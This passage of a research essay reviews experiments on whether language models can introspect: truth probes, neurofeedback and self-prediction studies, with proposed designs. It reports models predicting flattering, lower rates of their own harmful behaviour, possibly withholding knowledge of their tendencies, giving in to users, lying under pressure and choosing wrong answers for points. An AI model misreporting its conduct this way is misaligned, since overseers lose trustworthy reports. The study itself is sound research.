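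*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) followed this up a month later with newer models and 42 different scores. When Gemma-4-31B could write freely, it moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But another capable model that wrote the sentences and saw the scores moved Gemma's activations by a similar amount. When the sentence was fixed, so that the text could not explain any change, three of the ten models still moved their scores in the instructed direction, by 0.4 to 1.8 points on average. Very few of the 42 scores came from truth probes, so the averages are weak evidence about truth in particular.

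Poor control over a state is not a sign that it is unconscious. Nobody can make themselves believe that Chicago is in Canada, even for a large reward, yet people can easily say where they think it is. These experiments are more useful for their methods, especially the fixed sentence and the comparison with another writer.

### A version with a truth probe

A more direct test would use a truth probe's readings as the labels for statements where the probe and the model's answer disagree. No published study seems to do this. Aoki and colleagues come closest, since they combined feedback from a truth probe with direct questions about whether the statement was true. But their models' task was to change the reading, not report it, and the statements were not ones where the probe and the answer disagreed.

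The researcher would train a probe as Kaiser and Enderby did, including cases with forced answers, and apply it to statements left out of its training data. Each statement would get the label 1 if the probe classifies it as true and 0 if it classifies it as false. The model would receive labelled examples, then label new statements, including the one about Chicago.

Using only statements on which the probe and the answer disagree would ruin the experiment. Every statement that the model calls true would have the label 0, and every statement that it calls false would have the label 1. The model could get a perfect score by learning to give the opposite of its answer. The examples and the test therefore need equal numbers of all four combinations:

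| Model's answer | Probe reading | Label | Copying the answer | Reversing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| True | False | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| False | True | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| False | False | 0 | Right | Wrong |

Either shortcut then gets half the labels right overall, and only a model that tracks the reading itself can do well on all four rows.

A model could also do well by thinking harder about geography to work out the truth, because the probe will often be right where it disagrees with the model's answer. Testing a second model on the same examples would reveal this shortcut, because the second model could work out the truth too but would have no access to the first model's activations. Probes on the word vectors alone, like those of Singh and colleagues, would show how much the wording reveals.

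*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used other controls worth borrowing. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight open models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their yes-or-no answers were no better than chance, although in two of the models a probe could detect the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. To check that the test could detect success, Ferrara also ran it on a model trained to report such changes, which answered correctly on all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials. One untrained model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). A truth-probe experiment should therefore ask for confidence as well as a label.

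Suppose a model labels the disagreements correctly but still says that Chicago is in Canada. Information about the "false" reading can reach its output, so the state isn't completely inaccessible. The researcher could explain what the labels mean and ask again. If the model now says that Chicago is in the United States, it may be avowing a belief that earlier questions had failed to bring out, or it may be inferring the answer from the probe's reading. If it says that it represents the sentence as false but still maintains that Chicago is in Canada, it is in the same position as Moran's patient.

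If the model fails on the disagreements, it may have learned to copy its own answers. The researcher would need a positive control, such as wrong answers that the model is known to correct when challenged. A model that labels those answers correctly but fails on the Chicago sentence, over many sets of examples, would be a good candidate for having an inaccessible state. Whether that state is a belief would still depend on how else the model uses it, for example when it advises the traveller from Boston about a passport.

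## Self-prediction experiments

A model's prediction of its own behaviour is easier to check than a label for its activations, because researchers only have to run the model and see what it does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the standard test. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same facts to predict the first model's behaviour, and compared the two sets of predictions. If the first model does better, it may be using information about itself that the training examples don't contain.

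### Training a model to predict itself

In one task, Binder and colleagues had a model continue a list of animals. In a separate conversation, they asked it what the second character of its answer would be if someone asked it to continue that list. They asked about a property of the answer because, if they had asked for the answer itself, the model could have ignored the hypothetical wording and just continued the list. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

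Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour, using 30,000 examples for each model, and tested them on new kinds of prompts. Before training, the models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself, with an accuracy of 36.6%. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

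They also tested whether a model's predictions would change when its behaviour changed. They further trained a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, using 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved self-prediction. This changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have continued to predict its old behaviour.

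Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" may internally produce "Fuji" and then report the "u". If so, its predictions would change whenever its answers did.

Self-simulation would also explain the failures, because a model can't compute a long answer internally before it writes its first word. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

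### How special the access is

Llama might have an advantage only because it is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by testing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. For a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the direct measure is

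Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability that the model gives the sentence. The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, or whether each one is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. If models introspect, a model's replies should match its own Δ better than they match the Δ of a near-identical twin.

Similar models matched each other better than dissimilar ones, but a model had no extra advantage in matching itself. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25 on the sentence pairs where models disagreed. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. The models judged grammar accurately on the whole, so they understood the questions. Their answers about grammar seem largely separate from the knowledge that shapes their sentences,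 much as Stich thought people's were.

None of these models were trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues. But it suggests a comparison their experiment lacks, with a twin of Llama that could continue the animal list itself and would probably predict Llama almost as well as Llama does. Lindsey concludes from the two studies that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing.

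Later results are mixed:

- Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, though they didn't control for similarity.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones.
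- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they and each other would behave if a prompt were different, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that an accurate self-report depend causally on the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too easy to satisfy. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, the person could wake up, read the thermometer and correctly report a fever. The report depends causally on the fever, but it isn't introspective, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

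They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their experiments asked models to write a sentence and then say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. After writing a deliberately crazy sentence, the models nearly always said "high", whatever the setting was, because they were judging the sentence, as any reader could.

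Song and colleagues credit Binder and colleagues with evidence of privileged access, but self-simulation may not meet this definition. Anyone who can run Llama can give it the animal list and read the second character of its answer, which takes no more computation than asking the hypothetical question and is far more reliable. Binder and colleagues point out that running the model would be simpler. A model's report of a truth representation would more plausibly count as introspective if outsiders could detect that representation only by training a probe.

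### Predicting habits

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) asked models how often they behave in certain ways. Its nine evaluations cover demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user's objections, lying under pressure, and several kinds of rule-breaking by models acting as agents. In the test of giving in, a model answers questions on many academic subjects, and whenever it is right, a user insists on a different answer. The model has to predict how often it will give in on each subject, such as law or physics, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

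Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each of the last three with reasoning off and with a low level of reasoning, which made twelve configurations in total. As a control, they replaced "you" in the questions with "capable AI agents in general".

| Information provided | Whose answer, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
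|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's rates in other situations | An outside model, about this model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
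| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better with more information, but about equally well whether or not the question was about them, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The 0.35 is a little misleading, because averaging several models' predictions removes some of the noise in each. It is fairer to compare how well each model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour (0.27) and with every other model's (0.25). These correlations are so close that the predictions contained very little specific to the model making them.

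A result like this would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike. They nearly do on factual accuracy, because they do badly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the predictable variation was specific to a model. But about 97% was model-specific on one test of whether an airline's customer-service agent breaks company policy. That left a lot of model-specific behavior to predict, although predicting it meant forecasting a long conversation from its opening.

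The predictions may still contain a little self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for how other models behaved on average, predictions from the exact items still correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.12. They point out that this could also be because the model read the items differently from the other models in the comparison.

### Flattering answers and withheld ones

Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general did change the rates they predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. So the wording shifted predictions in the models' favor rather than simply lowering them.

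The models might know their real tendencies and withhold them. To check, Blandfort and Pawar used the *list experiment*, a method from survey research. The model sees a list of behaviours and says only how many of them it would engage in, not which ones. Some lists include the sensitive behaviour and others leave it out. If the average count is 2.6 with it and 2.2 without it, the implied rate is 40%, without the model ever reporting that behaviour directly. In the six smaller models, on four evaluations, these rates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour.

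This is stronger evidence against deliberate concealment than against a habit of denial. A person who fears exposure can safely include an embarrassing behaviour in the count, but a model that denies the behaviour out of habit may leave it out of the count too.

Other checks suggest that models withheld some knowledge. On a test of misuse under pressure, Llama 4 Maverick predicted a rate of zero in every situation until Blandfort and Pawar rephrased the question in slang and added that models do this all the time. Its predictions then correlated with its behaviour at 0.47. The same wording didn't improve the predictions of the other models they tried.

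More explicit questions had the opposite effect. In one evaluation, a model can earn more points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. A Gemini model at first predicted it would do this 75% of the time on average, but its prediction fell to zero when the question described the behaviour as picking wrong answers for points. The model's actual behaviour did not change, so the prediction depended on how bad the question made the behaviour sound.

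Another possibility is that the models weren't making predictions at all. In one comparison, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar noticed that models often answered the question about "you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the question about AI in general with an estimate of frequency. This fits Moran's distinction between avowal and self-attribution. Someone who says "I won't drink tonight" is making a commitment, and may still know that they drank on similar evenings. A model's "I would not" may likewise be a poor guide to what it could report about its habits if it answered as an observer.

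### Why both results can hold

Binder and colleagues asked about one answer to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. To test whether this explains the difference in their results, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models the way Binder and colleagues had. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and actual rates only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B improved from 34.2% to 70.2% on single answers, and from 0.13 to 0.20 on rates. The experiment reproduced the gain from training but didn't repeat the comparison with a second model, so it doesn't show whether a second model would predict the answers equally well.

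The activations that produce an answer may already contain what the model needs to predict it, in which case training only has to connect that information to the report. But no single run contains how often the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations. You can read a menu and say what you would order, but that won't tell you how often you order fish. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own rates of behaviour, the models got better at predicting the kind of rate they had practised, with little benefit elsewhere. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions could partly describe how they behaved before it.

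The studies also agree that models predict their own behavior poorly before training, even when they can see the exact prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models mostly fail to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances.

A "false" reading of the Chicago sentence is more like a single answer than a habit, because a probe can detect it while the model processes that one sentence. So the poor predictions of rates are weak evidence that such a state is inaccessible. Accurate predictions of single answers don't show that it is accessible either, for a different reason.

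### Simulating the answer

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether Chicago is in Canada, but also has a contrary belief that no question could bring out. A researcher asks it, "If someone asked you whether Chicago is in Canada, what would the first letter of your answer be?" The model simulates its answer, gets "yes", and replies "y". The prediction is correct, although the model hasn't reported its contrary belief. It could get a perfect score by doing the same for every sentence on which its answer and the probe disagree.

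Ellen could do this too. If a friend asked what she would tell a classmate about her biology grade, she would say "that I'm doing well", and her prediction would be correct. Self-deception doesn't make it harder to predict one's own avowals.

A model could therefore predict itself perfectly and still have a wholly inaccessible belief that not-p, because what it predicts is its avowal of p. Singh and colleagues make a related point about introspection in general. Self-simulation can give a model information that an outsider with the same prompt lacks, but it doesn't require the model to represent any of its own states.

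A failed prediction would be just as uninformative, because a model might be unable to work out the second character of its answer but still be able to say exactly what it believes about Chicago.

### Predictions that would bear on a hidden state

To learn anything about the contrary belief, researchers would have to ask the model to predict something that the belief influences but the avowal doesn't. The table shows what the model should predict if it relies only on its avowal, and what would happen if the contrary belief determined the result.

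| What the model predicts | Prediction from the avowal | Effect of the contrary belief |
|---|---|---|
| Where it would bet points that Chicago is | Canada | The United States |
| Its advice to an American flying there from Boston | Take a passport | No passport needed |
| Which folder it would open, if red means Canada and blue means not | Red | Blue |
| What a truth probe would read | True | False |

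The researcher would first have to observe what the model does. A bet may be just another way of answering the question, and if the model bets on Canada, its prediction of the bet is no more informative than its prediction of the answer. If it bets on the United States, steering the representation towards "true" should change the bet. The researcher would then ask for the prediction in a separate conversation, so that the model can't infer it from its earlier behaviour. Psychologists did something similar when they compared people's explicit and implicit attitudes and found that people's predictions of their own behaviour mostly followed the explicit ones.

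Suppose that, in the folder task, a model correctly predicts which folder it will open 90% of the time when its answers and actions agree. The researcher then collects cases like Chicago, where it says one thing and acts on another. If the model predicts its actions from its avowals, it should be right in only about 10% of these cases. If the cases merely confuse it, it should be right about 50% of the time, as if guessing. A score far below 50% would be the most interesting result, because the model would be predicting its actions as if it believed what it says. An avowal-gap account should lead us to expect such a score, although a better question might still bring out the contrary belief.

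A high score would be harder to interpret. The model could simulate the folder task, and the contrary belief might influence the simulation as it does the real choice. The model would then correctly predict "blue" without reporting why. Similarly, Ellen might foresee that she would avoid a new adviser without recognising that she thinks she is doing badly. She could also infer the belief from the avoidance. She would then attribute the belief to herself without avowing it, as Moran's patient does.

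The Chicago case also needs the generic control. A model asked which folder a capable AI agent would open might answer "blue" only because Chicago isn't in Canada. As with training and neurofeedback, the researcher would need sentences whose truth or falsity doesn't reveal the model's state, and a second model for comparison.

Existing experiments come only partway to this design. Naphade and colleagues gave models ethical dilemmas and compared their immediate choices, their predictions of what they would choose after reasoning, and what they actually chose after reasoning. They measured the differences with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

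KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*_i ln(*p*_i / *q*_i),

which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model chooses option A 90% of the time after reasoning. If it chooses A only 50% of the time when it answers immediately, the divergence is about 0.37. If it predicts an 80% chance of choosing A, the divergence is about 0.04.

GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. So a model's prediction can differ from the answer it would give immediately. But asking for a prediction may simply have made the model think more carefully about the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the prompt. In one example, this accounted for about a quarter of the change.

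Blandfort and Pawar's test of lying under pressure includes the contrary belief that this design needs. It uses statements that a model affirms when asked neutrally but may deny when its instructions push it to. When shown the exact items, models predicted where they would lie with a correlation of 0.20, and did better (0.37) when asked about AI agents in general. The models withhold these beliefs under pressure but state them freely without it, so the beliefs are not inaccessible.

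Blandfort and Pawar suggest training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations as it answers, though they didn't examine activations themselves. If the probe succeeded where the model's own predictions failed, the activations would contain information that the model doesn't report. For a truth representation, the equivalent would be to ask the model to predict the probe's reading. This is the neurofeedback task with a description of the labels instead of examples.
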